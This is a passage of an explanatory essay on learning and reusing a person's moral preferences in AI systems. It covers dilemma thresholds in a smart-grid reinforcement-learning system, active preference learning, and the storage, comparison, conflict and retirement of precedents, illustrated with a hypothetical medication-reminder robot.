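Chaput built a system around the conflict rule. It runs in a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network where each building has a program that decides how much energy to use, store, buy or sell. The programs are designed to respect four values: the occupants' wellbeing, affordability, equity between buildings and environmental sustainability. They learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and using the resulting rewards to estimate how good each action is in each situation.

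Chaput's earlier versions combined the rewards for the four values into one number. This version keeps a separate learned score for each action and value, because combining them can hide a conflict between values. For example, three actions might score (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two values. All three average 0.5, so a program given only the averages can't distinguish them, even though the first action serves both values moderately and each of the others sacrifices one entirely. Using the lower of the two scores instead of the average has the same defect, since (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both become 0.2.

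The margin rule would flag the three tied actions, because a tie is the smallest possible margin. But it would not flag a choice between (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), whose averages differ by 0.1. The program would choose the first action, which barely satisfies the second value. Requiring a minimum of 0.4 on each value would rule that action out.

In Chaput's system, users express a preference about such trade-offs by choosing an action instead of setting the weights in a weighted sum. The right weights could arguably express the same preference, but Chaput gives two reasons against using them. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of the thesis, points out that weights assume that people can trade one moral value for another at a numerical rate, and that they suit machines better than people. It is also hard to foresee what behaviour a weight will produce. Choosing an action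 is easier to understand, but a chosen action doesn't tell the system what to do in a different kind of situation, whereas weights do.

### Learning the options before asking about them

The system first learns what each action does in a training phase, without involving the user. Otherwise, it might ask her to resolve a conflict that doesn't exist. Suppose it has tried one action many times and reliably estimated its scores on two values as (0.8, 0.7). It has tried another action only once, and by luck that action seems to score (1, 0.3), so the user appears to face a choice between the two values. If the second action's real scores are (0.75, 0.3), it is worse on both values and the system didn't need to ask her.

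To make the comparison fair, the program always picks the action it has tried least in the current situation. It also explores from five starting points, one that weights the four values equally and four that each put 0.9 on a single value. These weights guide only the search for candidate actions, not the later decisions. The learned actions stay fixed after this phase, so the system can't adapt to changes in the grid until someone retrains it.

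Maria's robot can't learn this way in her home, because it would have to call her daughter dozens of times to find out how intrusive a call is. It would need a simulation or scores from people to learn from instead.

### Thresholds and contexts

Once in use, the system discards any action if another scores at least as high on all four values and higher on at least one. Chaput first defined a dilemma as any situation in which more than one action remained. Every situation in his early experiments met this definition. For example, an action scoring 0.9 on all four values could not eliminate one that scored 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest.

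He therefore added thresholds, which the user sets separately for each value. With a threshold of 80% on wellbeing, an action is acceptable only if it reaches at least 80% of the score it would have earned with perfect rewards. The thresholds are percentages because raw scores grow with training. A score of 6 is good after 5,000 steps, when the maximum is near 7, but mediocre after 10,000, when the maximum is near 11.

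If any actions meet all four thresholds, the system takes the one with the highest total without asking the user. Otherwise, the situation is a dilemma. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin) also allows either/or thresholds, such as at least 60% on both ecology and wellbeing, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on wellbeing.

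The system asks the user about a dilemma only if she hasn't already settled one like it. When she settles a dilemma, she picks an action and then defines a context, the range of situations in which the system should take that action again. Each situation is described by eleven numbers, such as the hour and the energy available, and she uses sliders to set a lower and an upper bound for each. If a later dilemma falls within all the bounds, the system repeats her choice. The system therefore asks only when the conflict rule and a version of the precedent rule both require it.

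Chaput tried to group similar dilemmas automatically before he gave this job to the user. One method treated two situations as alike if the system's five internal maps all classified them the same way, and it produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps. Another method clustered situations by the distance between them, and it also created far too many groups. More fundamentally, equal distances can matter differently to people. A choice at 2:00 and one at 2:01 are probably the same, but a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% may cross a threshold that matters to the user.

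Bounds work less well for reasons that depend on a combination of circumstances. Maria may accept spoken reminders in the morning if she is alone, and in the evening if she is alone or her only guests are family. One set of ranges can't express that, so she would need several contexts, and she would have to notice that the guests mattered.

### Forty-two questions in ten thousand steps

Chaput tested the system on himself because he lacked the resources for a panel of ordinary users. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, it asked him 42 times to settle a dilemma and define a context, mostly in the first 50 steps. The first context covered only the unusual situation at the start, but the second covered about 400 later dilemmas and the third about 800.

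The thresholds were probably too high, because all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas. Chaput calls this a sort of worst case, and lower thresholds would have meant fewer questions. The number of options in each dilemma was manageable. Chaput and colleagues report that the system had 45 candidate actions at each step, and that an average of 16 remained after it removed those that were clearly worse. It then dropped near-duplicates, which differed by less than 3% on every setting, and this left the user between 2 and 7 actions to compare.

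The figure of 42 is encouraging about user effort but isn't evidence of accuracy. A user who drew one enormous context would have to answer only one question. To show that the contexts were well drawn, Chaput would have had to check whether he agreed with the system's decisions in some of the roughly 9,950 dilemmas it settled alone. The chapter describes three simulated users with fixed rules, such as an ecologist who protects the environment only while comfortable, but reports no results for them. Chaput also designed the system, so he was more likely than other users to know how wide a context should be.

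Real respondents had more trouble setting the thresholds. Chaput (2025), in the French-language talk *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, described a questionnaire in which people used a mock version of the system on four situations. They struggled because it is hard to put a number on how much ecology one requires before seeing any choices. One respondent suggested working out the thresholds from people's choices instead.

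The respondents also disagreed about whether they wanted to be asked. In 75 responses they were content to have a situation treated as a dilemma and to settle it themselves, while in 17 they were not. One respondent who preferred automation said they had other things to do. Support for being asked would probably fall with use, because answering questions at home for months is much more tiring than considering four situations in a questionnaire.

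Chaput thinks it is safer to set the thresholds too high than too low. High thresholds burden the user with questions, but with low ones the system settles dilemmas alone by taking the action with the best average, which may not be what the user wants. This holds as long as the user keeps answering carefully. If Maria starts saying "yes, fine" to make the robot stop talking, the system will store those answers and repeat them, so the high thresholds will have made its decisions worse.

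### Choosing the question that teaches most

So far, the robot has asked questions to settle the decision at hand. It can also ask questions to learn about Maria's weights, and then it can choose which question to ask. Active learning methods choose each question for what the answer is expected to teach, given the answers so far.

One such question is whether Maria would prefer a spoken reminder or a discreet text to her daughter. The two profiles that fitted her acceptance of the reminder predict opposite answers, so if the robot considers them equally likely, one reliable answer settles which is right. Asking her to choose between the reminder and waiting would teach the robot nothing, because both profiles predict that she would choose the reminder.

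Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe two common ways to find such questions. One takes the comparison that is closest to a tie under the best current estimate. With the robot's working weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the text and the reminder both total 0.63, so this method would pick the same question. The other method is Bayesian, which means that it keeps track of how probable each possible profile is. It calculates

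expected gain = H(y | x, S) − E[H(y | x, f)]

Here x is the question, y the answer, S the set of earlier answers and f a possible profile. H measures uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome, and E is the average over the possible profiles. When Maria is asked to choose between the text and the reminder, the robot can't predict her answer but could if it knew her profile, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the options were so alike that she would answer at random whatever her profile, the gain would be 1 − 1 = 0.

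That second case matters because researchers disagree about the value of near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about them because they are the most ambiguous. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) warns that answers to ambiguous comparisons are inherently unreliable, and looks for informative questions that people can still answer confidently. The warning seems especially apt for moral questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same people the same kidney-allocation questions in ten sessions, and Keswani and colleagues cite it as evidence that answers vary more when a choice feels difficult. A robot that asks Maria only about near-ties will therefore collect her least dependable answers.

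A system can also waste questions by always asking about the current best option. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that the search can then settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For example, Maria's robot might spend weeks refining the timing of its reminders without discovering that she would rather get a text.

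The robot also doesn't need to learn everything about Maria. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) gives clinicians a fixed number of comparisons, set by the time they have, and chooses the ones that should make treatment decisions most accurate for the patients concerned. The robot would likewise ask Maria about missed pills and visitors, and skip details of her weights that would never change what it does.

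### When moral preferences break the assumptions

Active learning works well when people's preferences are stable, the model has the right form and answers contain little noise. Keswani and colleagues doubted that moral preferences meet these conditions, so they ran simulations to test what happens when each one fails. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases with 3 to 15 features and gave up to 50 answers. The researchers then measured how well the learned weights predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 simulated people for each setting. When all three conditions held, both active methods were more accurate than asking random questions.

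In some simulations, the simulated people changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 answers, which broke the first assumption. Some began to care about a single feature, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well, and even after a complete switch it overtook random questions within about 20 further answers. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. Both methods use earlier answers to choose each question, so after a change they keep choosing questions based on preferences the person no longer has.

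The second assumption fails if people don't add up weighted features. Some of the simulated people followed a short series of if-then rules, some gave a feature more weight when another was present, and some used information that the learner lacked. The further their way of deciding was from a weighted sum, the less accurate the learned weights were and the smaller the advantage of active learning. For people who used if-then rules on a few features, active learning did only as well as random questions, or worse. This is a serious concern for moral decisions, because a short rule could match the answers of MedEthEx's ethicists but no weighted sum of its scores could.

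The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even with a lot of noise if people had steady weights but sometimes made mistakes when comparing two close options, as Maria would if she pressed the wrong button. But active learning had almost no advantage if the weights changed from one question to the next, as they would if Maria cared more about privacy on some days than on others.

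The simulations show where active learning can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, whose preferences may change in ways that nobody has simulated. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both random and actively chosen comparisons. Two later projects come from neighbouring fields, and neither dealt with one person's moral preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection of examples for training language models on human preferences, using the same budget for each, and its title suggests that active selection struggled to do better than random. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) tested a system in simulation and on people, and applied it to planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer.

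Active learning looks promising in Maria's case because the robot has only three value weights to learn. But if it also has to learn how guests, the time of day and the type of pill affect what she wants, the number of features soon approaches ten. Her first answers are also the most likely to change, because people often form their preferences about an unfamiliar situation while making choices in it. A cautious design would begin with random comparisons drawn from her ordinary week and let the robot choose its own questions once her answers had settled.

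## Storing an accepted decision as a precedent

Once Maria has accepted a reminder about her heart pill, the robot can reuse that decision the next time she misses the pill, without asking her or adding up weighted scores. To do this, it needs a record of the morning, a way to tell whether a later morning is similar enough, and a way to stop relying on the record when it no longer fits.

### What to record

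| Field | Entry for the first missed heart pill |
|---|---|
| Features | Dose risk 0.8, delay 0.25, visitor 0 |
| Options | Wait, remind her aloud, notify her daughter |
| Decision | Remind her aloud |
| Verdict | Accepted by Maria |
| Reason | "I'd have forgotten it" |
| Date | 3 March |

Each feature runs from 0 to 1. Dose risk measures how much harm a missed dose could do. Delay reaches 1 at four hours, so a pill that is an hour late has a delay of 0.25. The visitor feature is 1 if someone else is in the room.

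The list of options shows which alternatives Maria's verdict covered. If the robot later learns to send a discreet text to her watch, her acceptance in March is no evidence that she prefers a voice to a text. The date matters because her prescription may change.

At least one program makes good use of the reason behind a decision, which a designer could easily leave out of the stored precedent. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a medication robot with a case base of expert judgements. Each case describes a situation and a possible action, and records whether the expert found the action acceptable and which value the expert was protecting. The program uses that value when it decides whether to follow the expert.

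Maria's reason could help in the same way. "I'd have forgotten it" supports reminders for other pills she tends to forget, whereas "I wasn't busy" would support speaking only when she is free. If she gives no reason, the robot should leave the field blank rather than store its own guess as something she said.

### Which cases to keep

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose collecting judged cases to guide language models. They warn that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't much care about its outcome or if it lacks key details. If Maria accepts a decision by calling out "fine" from the shower, that case may have both weaknesses.

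A robot that stores every clear verdict will also fill its case base with near-copies, because Maria takes the same pill every morning. When a new case has the same features and verdict as a stored one, the robot could instead add to a counter on the stored case. The most useful cases to keep are those in which her verdict differed from the prediction based on stored cases. These include rejections, because the robot can't learn from accepted reminders alone where the reminders should stop.

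### Measuring similarity

A simple measure subtracts the weighted differences between the two situations from 1:

similarity = 1 − (w₁ × difference in risk + w₂ × difference in delay + w₃ × difference in visitor)

Suppose the feature weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the robot reuses a decision if the similarity is at least 0.75. The table compares four later situations with the stored one. The pill is again an hour late in each.

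| New situation | Dose risk | Visitor | Similarity (weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Similarity (weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart pill, Maria alone | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vitamin, Maria alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Heart pill, visitor present | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mild painkiller, Maria alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

With the first weights, the score for the vitamin case drops by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to 0.58, so the robot doesn't reuse the reminder, which seems right. But the visitor's presence lowers the score by only 0.2, so the heart pill case scores 0.80 and the robot speaks aloud, revealing to the visitor that Maria has a heart condition. A robot that asks only when it has no similar precedent would not ask Maria first, because the stored case counts as similar by this measure.

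Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 lower the score when a visitor is present to 0.60, which prevents the mistake. But because dose risk counts for less, the mild painkiller's score rises from 0.64 to 0.76, and the robot starts to nag Maria about a drug she can safely skip.

Changing the weights can't solve this problem in general. A threshold of 0.75 allows similarity to drop by up to 0.25, so a feature with a weight of 0.25 or less can never prevent reuse by itself. Delay has a weight of 0.2 in both sets, so even when the heart pill is four hours late, the similarity is 0.85 and the robot repeats the mild reminder it gave after one hour. Since the weights add up to 1, no more than three features can each weigh more than 0.25. If a fourth feature should also prevent reuse by itself, the designer must raise the threshold or require an exact match on that feature before calculating similarity.

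An exact match is better for visitors, because announcing Maria's illness to a stranger is unacceptable even if the situation is otherwise very similar to the old one. The robot can still adapt the old decision by sending the reminder to her watch. But she has never judged that option, so the robot should treat it as a new decision that needs her verdict.

Someone also has to choose the features. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing legal reasoning with AI alignment, Caputo (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways, so the hard part is working out which similarities matter. If the features left out visitors, the mornings with and without one would have a similarity of 1.00 whatever the weights. Chaput's system avoids feature weights by letting the user draw the boundaries of each stored choice, but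 it still needs the right features.

### Programs that decide from earlier cases

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a Northwestern University program built to reproduce the moral judgements of people in psychology studies. MoralDM reuses its own earlier decisions. In one scenario, diverting a food convoy would save 1,000 people in one refugee camp but cause 100 deaths in another, and participants tended not to divert it. MoralDM can reach the same answer from a stored decision about road safety. In that earlier case, moving funds from one area to another would have saved 200 lives instead of 50, but the people in the first area would have died. The program left the funds where they were.

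MoralDM compares the structure of scenarios, meaning who can act, what the act causes and who is harmed, because comparing lists of features would make a convoy and a road-safety budget look quite different. A precedent counts if its similarity to the new scenario is above a threshold and the outcomes of the two options have roughly the same relation in both scenarios, such as "close" or "far apart". Each precedent that counts has one vote, and the average similarity breaks a tie.

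A second part of MoralDM applies general rules at the same time. If the two parts disagree, the program follows the rules, so its precedents only matter where the rules give no answer. On 12 scenarios from one study, the rules alone gave the participants' usual answer in 8, and the whole program did so in 11. The precedents alone also did so in 11.

Dehghani and colleagues also tested how the precedents performed as the library grew. They took eight solved scenarios, built all 254 possible libraries of one to seven cases, and tested each library on the scenarios it left out. Larger libraries gave more correct answers and left fewer scenarios unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% with one case to 25% (two of eight) with seven, but the change was not statistically significant. Every stored decision agreed with the study participants, so the wrong answers came from poor matches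 rather than bad precedents, whereas a home robot would have both problems.

Two simulated care robots instead use precedents to decide when to break a rule. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), a robot follows an older resident around the house to record daily activities. The resident tells it not to come into the bathroom, then stays there longer than usual. An ethical governor, a module that checks the robot's possible actions, finds the three most similar cases in a case base validated by an experienced care practitioner and gives closer cases more weight. The governor lets the robot break the rule only if these cases support doing so and the action fits the robot's "character", the settings for how much each value matters.

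When the simulated resident never came out of the bathroom, the robot with the precedents went in after about 15 minutes. A robot that strictly obeyed the rules stayed outside, and one that added up the benefits and harms waited much longer. In another run, the resident just took 20 minutes instead of the usual ten, and the robot with the precedents intruded for no benefit. It could not see through the door, and past cases could not have shown what was happening inside.

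Ramanayake and Nallur's later version deals with a resident who acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the pill. A rule requires the robot to report this to a care worker, but the robot could also remind the resident again or simply log the missed dose. The researchers gave four robots the same rules and expert cases but different characters. For the first missed dose of a low-risk drug, the expert judged that the robot should log it after some further reminders. A robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk did so, while a more cautious one that also favoured autonomy kept reminding the resident. A robot that favoured wellbeing eventually alerted the care worker. When missing the drug could be fatal, all four alerted the care worker.

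Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking about a low-risk drug. But the ethicists took into account each robot's character, rules and expert cases, so a high rating partly means the robot behaved as its settings implied. The ratings don't show whether a resident would want to live with the robot.

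The most useful part of this design for Maria is the log, where the governor records which cases influenced each decision and how similar each one was. Her robot could explain that it spoke in front of her friend because she had accepted a reminder on 3 March. She could reply that she had been alone that day, without needing to understand the similarity formula.

Truth-Teller offers a better way to find such differences. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, illustrate the program with a lawyer, Victor, and a baseball coach, Terry. Victor must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled a complex transaction like hers. Terry has discovered that his team's star player is three months too old for the league. The program compares the two dilemmas in four steps:

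1. It matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience and Terry's duty to uphold the rules both count as fairness.
2. It marks what strengthens or weakens each reason. Fairness weighs more for Victor because a client places special trust in a lawyer.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that matter most to the argument.
4. It writes the comparison in ordinary prose.

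Truth-Teller concludes that either man could have the stronger case for telling the truth, and gives the arguments for each. The same method, applied to Maria's two mornings, would find that protecting her health is a reason in both, but keeping her illness private from a guest is a reason in only one. A similarity of 0.80 does not show that difference. The drawback is the work of describing each case. Truth-Teller relied on hierarchies of reasons and about 80 kinds of relationship, such as family members or seller and customer, and a home robot would have to identify the relevant ones from a conversation in the kitchen.

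A robot that helps older adults practise sorting pills uses much simpler cases. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues designed it to choose between honest feedback and false encouragement. They based its cases on a survey of 100 members of the public and valid responses from 22 ethics experts. Each case records only whether the person is doing acceptably and whether they are calm or frustrated. It also stores a probability for each action, which the robot uses to choose at random. This reflects disagreement among the respondents, but it would be a strange way to follow one person's precedents. If Maria accepts a reminder, she probably doesn't expect the robot to decide at random next time. The researchers propose adding new cases during use, but only as a suggestion.

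The judgements behind all these programs come from experts, survey respondents or study participants. Chaput's stored choices are closer to Maria's precedents, because the user makes them. The other programs show that a machine can find and apply earlier moral decisions, but not that it can use one person's accepted decisions to make later ones that the same person accepts.

### Should a precedent bind the robot?

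Caputo notes that judges sometimes have to follow precedents they disagree with, although higher courts can overrule those precedents and even a supreme court can abandon its own. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, describe this constraint by precedent as one of the foundations of case-based reasoning in AI and law.

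The reason model is a formal account of how precedents constrain later decisions. When a court decides a case, it ranks the reasons for its decision above the reasons against, and later decisions must not reverse that ranking. In Maria's case, the ranking could be that the danger of missing her heart pill for an hour outweighs her dislike of interruptions. If she is alone again and the same pill is two hours late, the reasons for speaking are at least as strong and there is no new reason against it, so the precedent requires the robot to speak.

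The same precedent does not bind the robot in the vitamin case, because the reason for speaking is weaker. It also does not bind when a visitor is present, because Maria's privacy is a new reason for silence. The strict rule therefore handles both situations correctly without feature weights. But the designer must know whether each feature favours speaking or silence, and most new situations will differ enough from the stored ones that the precedents do not settle what the robot should do.

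*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) argues that precedents play a different role in ethics than in these legal models. In ethics, they support arguments that further considerations can defeat. The proposed logic first generates presumptive arguments from the precedents, then uses a formal theory of argument to determine which a rational person should accept.

Suppose the robot starts with the argument that it should remind Maria aloud because she accepted a similar reminder in March. A visitor is present, so the robot has a second argument, that speaking would reveal Maria's illness, and this defeats the first. The robot then recognises the visitor as Maria's daughter, who already knows about the heart condition, and this defeats the privacy argument. Nothing now defeats the argument from the precedent, so the robot speaks. A similarity score would have treated the daughter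 and a stranger alike if its visitor feature was only 0 or 1.

The case for binding precedents is weaker for Maria than for a court. People rely on courts to treat like cases alike, so a judge who ignores precedent may be unfair to somebody. Maria's precedents come from her own verdicts and mostly concern her own life, so if she changes her mind about reminders, she can depart from what she said in March without wronging anyone.

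But a robot that can always find a new argument against a precedent will be hard to predict. A sensible compromise is for the precedent to bind the robot, though not Maria, when the reasons for the decision are at least as strong as before and nothing new counts against it. In other situations, the robot would follow the precedent unless there was any relevant difference. A fixed limit overrides both kinds of precedent, so no number of accepted silences can allow the robot to wait when Maria has collapsed.

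### Case repositories for language models

Some researchers want to use precedents to guide AI systems that serve many people. Language models often learn how to behave from broad principles. In Constitutional AI, for instance, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Feng and colleagues propose adding a repository of judged cases, partly because people who disagree about principles may still agree about what to do in a particular case.

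They tried parts of the process on legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold users' data and wanted a legal strategy. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts then discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate, from refusing to help to giving specific facts, and what would change their minds. For the game company, it mattered where the company operated, whether children played the game and what data it collected.

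Next, the language model GPT-4 wrote variations on each question by changing one of these details at a time. In the game company's question, advertisers collected no data in one version, collected data but kept it to themselves in another, and shared it with the company in a third. In the last step of the proposed process, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer would be. They also correct any variations that make no sense.

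Changing one detail at a time would also help Maria's robot find the limits of a precedent. Starting from the accepted reminder, it could ask what she would want if her daughter, a friend or a plumber were there. If she would accept the reminder in front of her daughter but not the friend, the robot has learned a limit that it could not have learned from mornings when she was alone. It should ask about only a few likely changes, because questions about ten variations on every accepted decision would soon annoy her.

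Caputo also sees an advantage in cases, because they show what people mean by a principle such as fairness. But he thinks the proposal lacks a way to determine how a model will extend those cases to a new situation. The experts' choice of which details to vary also excludes distinctions other people might consider important. He suggests that the public first choose principles and a language model then generate borderline cases for those principles for people to judge.

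Caputo also wants people to discuss how models should draw analogies, much as a legislature can pass a law to correct the way a court has extended its earlier decisions. Maria could then correct the robot's comparison as well as its decision. The robot would learn more from "You should have noticed the guest" than from "don't do that". This is much harder with millions of users, since they won't agree on which differences matter, and Caputo's suggestion leaves open whose view of the analogy should prevail.

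The repository is a proposal supported by early examples. Caputo reports that nobody had used it to train a language model at the time of writing. He first wrote his essay in spring 2024 and has since begun working with the researchers.

### When precedents conflict

Suppose Maria rejects the spoken reminder she got in front of her friend, and the robot stores the case. A week later she misses the heart pill again while a neighbour is in the hall, where he might overhear. The robot sets the visitor feature to 0.5. With feature weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the new situation has a similarity of 0.80 to both the morning when she accepted a reminder and the occasion when she rejected one. Both scores are above the threshold, so both precedents apply, and they conflict. The robot could ask Maria what to do, but it would have to avoid mentioning the pill aloud, so a text to her watch would be safer.

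Usually one precedent is a better match than the other. Verheij (2017) points out in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* that a better match can overrule the case one would otherwise follow. A system that counts votes can follow the worse matches instead. Suppose the case base contains 30 accepted reminders from mornings when Maria was alone and one rejection with a friend present. The friend visits again, and the feature weights are the original 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The rejection matches perfectly, while each accepted reminder has a similarity of 0.80.

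If every case above the threshold has one vote, as in MoralDM, the robot speaks by 30 votes to 1. The bathroom robot's method would not necessarily help. It uses only the three closest cases and gives a weight of 5 to each one within a distance of 0.2. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the rejection has a weight of 5 and two accepted reminders have a combined weight of 10. The robot would again speak in exactly the situation where Maria had told it not to. Following only the closest case would keep it quiet. Merging the 30 identical cases into one would also work, because MoralDM's vote would then be tied and its tie-break favours the closer match.

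Counting several precedents helps because any one verdict might be a mistake. But 30 verdicts on the same kind of morning are not 30 pieces of evidence about what Maria wants when her friend is there.

Two cases with identical features and opposite verdicts are harder to handle. The features may leave out something that matters to Maria, as happened with the contradictions in GenEth's dialogue, or she may have changed her mind. Until the robot knows which, it needs a way to use the rest of its case base. The original reason model assumes that all precedents are consistent. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use a generalised version that drops this assumption, and aim to explain its conclusions as arguments. In this version, a new decision must not create further inconsistency. If Maria has both accepted and rejected the same reminder about her heart pill, the robot can still follow her consistent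 verdicts about eye drops without first resolving that conflict.

### How one mistake spreads

A bad precedent can do more damage than a single bad decision, because the robot repeats it. Suppose Maria says "fine" to a reminder out of habit. The robot stores the reminder as accepted and gives another one in the next similar situation. If she says nothing and the robot treats her silence as acceptance, it stores a second precedent that exists only because of the first. After 20 repetitions, the case base seems to contain strong evidence that she accepts reminders, although Maria has given only one careless answer.

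Copies can also extend a precedent to situations the original would not have matched. With the original feature weights, the heart pill has a risk of 0.8 and the vitamin has a risk of 0.1, so their similarity is 0.58 and the robot doesn't remind Maria about the vitamin. Then she misses a pill with a risk of 0.4. Its similarity to the heart pill is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, just above the threshold, so the robot reminds her and stores the new case. When she next misses the vitamin, its similarity to this new case is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, so the robot reminds her to take it, even though the threshold and weights haven't changed and she has never clearly accepted a reminder about anything except her heart pill.

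The simplest protection is to create a precedent only from a clear verdict. The robot can log each reuse, but should compare new situations with the original case, not the copies. The vitamin would then still have a similarity of 0.58. Each log entry should also identify the case it came from, so that if Maria later says the first reminder was a mistake, the robot can find every decision that depended on it.

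These measures don't reveal whether the first verdict was careless, so the robot also has to check with her occasionally. If it asks about a random one in ten of the decisions it reuses, a bad precedent has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being reused 20 times without a question. Asking about one in five would reduce this to about 1% but double the number of interruptions. One in ten is probably enough for a spoken reminder, but the robot should check a precedent for sending health information to other people the first time it reuses it.

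### Retiring and deleting cases

Ramanayake and Nallur recommend updating the case base regularly because ethical standards change. Their governor's log makes this easier, since a designer can find the cases that led to an unwelcome decision and correct them. They do not specify when to remove a case.

The robot should suspend a precedent when one of the facts behind it changes, such as Maria's prescription, her diagnosis or who lives in the house. The precedent's age is a poor test by itself, because a year-old verdict on a pill she still takes may be good, while last week's may be useless if her doctor has since changed the dose. If she hasn't given a verdict on a case for many months, the robot can confirm her last one with her before using it again.

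A system can retire a case without erasing it. Caputo gives the example of the US Supreme Court's test for when the government may restrict speech. The court once asked whether the speech created a "clear and present danger", and later replaced this with a narrower test of "imminent lawless action". The old test no longer decides cases, but the court's decision to replace it still helps to explain the new one. Maria's robot could likewise mark a case as superseded and link it to the verdict that replaced it. The robot could then explain why it stopped giving a reminder that she used to accept.

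Maria may still want some records erased. The case base contains details of her illness, routines and visitors, and she may not want her daughter or a repair technician to read them. If she asks the robot to delete a case, it must also delete any copies, or the decision will remain without the record that explains it. The robot may also have used the verdict to adjust her value weights, and deleting the case would not undo that.

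A precedent can still be sound when a user rejects a decision based on it. When Maria objected to being reminded in front of her friend, the precedent from March was still a good guide to what she wanted when alone. If the robot retired it, she would lose reminders that she finds useful. The robot should instead keep the precedent but apply it only when nobody else can hear.

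## Responding to a rejection by showing the value weights

When Maria objected to a reminder in front of her friend, the friend's presence was an obvious clue to the reason. Usually the robot has fewer clues. If it mentions the heart pill while she is alone and she says "no, stop that", it has to work out what she is objecting to before it changes anything.

| What may be wrong | What Maria might say | What the robot should change |
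|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I took it at seven" | Its record of the pill |
| An option's score | "That voice makes me jump" | The autonomy score of a spoken reminder |
| A missing option | "Why not send it to my watch?" | The list of options |
| A missing value | "I was talking to my sister" | The list of values, by adding company |
| The weights | "I'd rather take the risk than be nagged" | The weights on health and autonomy |
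| The timing | "Not before I've had my coffee" | The time of the reminder |

Only the complaint about nagging is a reason to change the weights. A robot that adjusts the weights after every rejection will mishandle the other five, and the damage may not show for weeks. Suppose Maria had taken her pill from a spare packet, so the sensor in her pillbox was wrong. If the robot responds by putting health below autonomy, it will keep quiet the next time she really forgets.

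A wrong score is especially easy to mistake for a wrong weight, because correcting either one can stop the robot from speaking. Correcting the autonomy score of a spoken reminder affects only spoken reminders. Lowering the weight on health would also stop the robot from speaking, but it would affect decisions that don't involve speech too, such as whether to message her doctor about swollen ankles.

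### Two profiles behind one "no"

Even if the weights are wrong, a bare rejection doesn't show how to change them. Maria may care more about autonomy than health. With weights of 0.3 on health, 0.5 on autonomy and 0.2 on privacy, waiting scores 0.69 and the reminder 0.61. Or she may care so much about her health that she finds a reminder too weak and wants her daughter told, as with the earlier weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

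Averaging the two profiles gives weights of 0.55, 0.325 and 0.125. With those weights the robot gives the reminder again, which Maria has said she doesn't want.

If she says she wanted the robot to wait, that rules out the second profile. Waiting beats the reminder only if autonomy outweighs health, so health must have less than half of the total weight. If she names her daughter instead, health must have more than half.

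A robot that guesses why a user rejected its reminder may go quiet when the user wanted more help. Of all the combinations of weights that add up to 1, half favour waiting over the reminder and about 14% favour notifying the daughter. If every combination were equally likely beforehand, a robot that treated each rejection as a request for silence would be wrong about one time in five.

### What to ask first

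The robot could just stop and undo whatever it can. This is the least trouble for Maria and may be all she wants while she is busy. But the robot learns only that something was wrong, and will probably make the same mistake tomorrow.

If the robot asks "What should I have done?", Maria can give one short answer. Her answer distinguishes between the two profiles, and it can reveal a missing option if she names something the robot hadn't considered. It can't distinguish between all the causes of her rejection, because she would also say "nothing" if she had already taken the pill.

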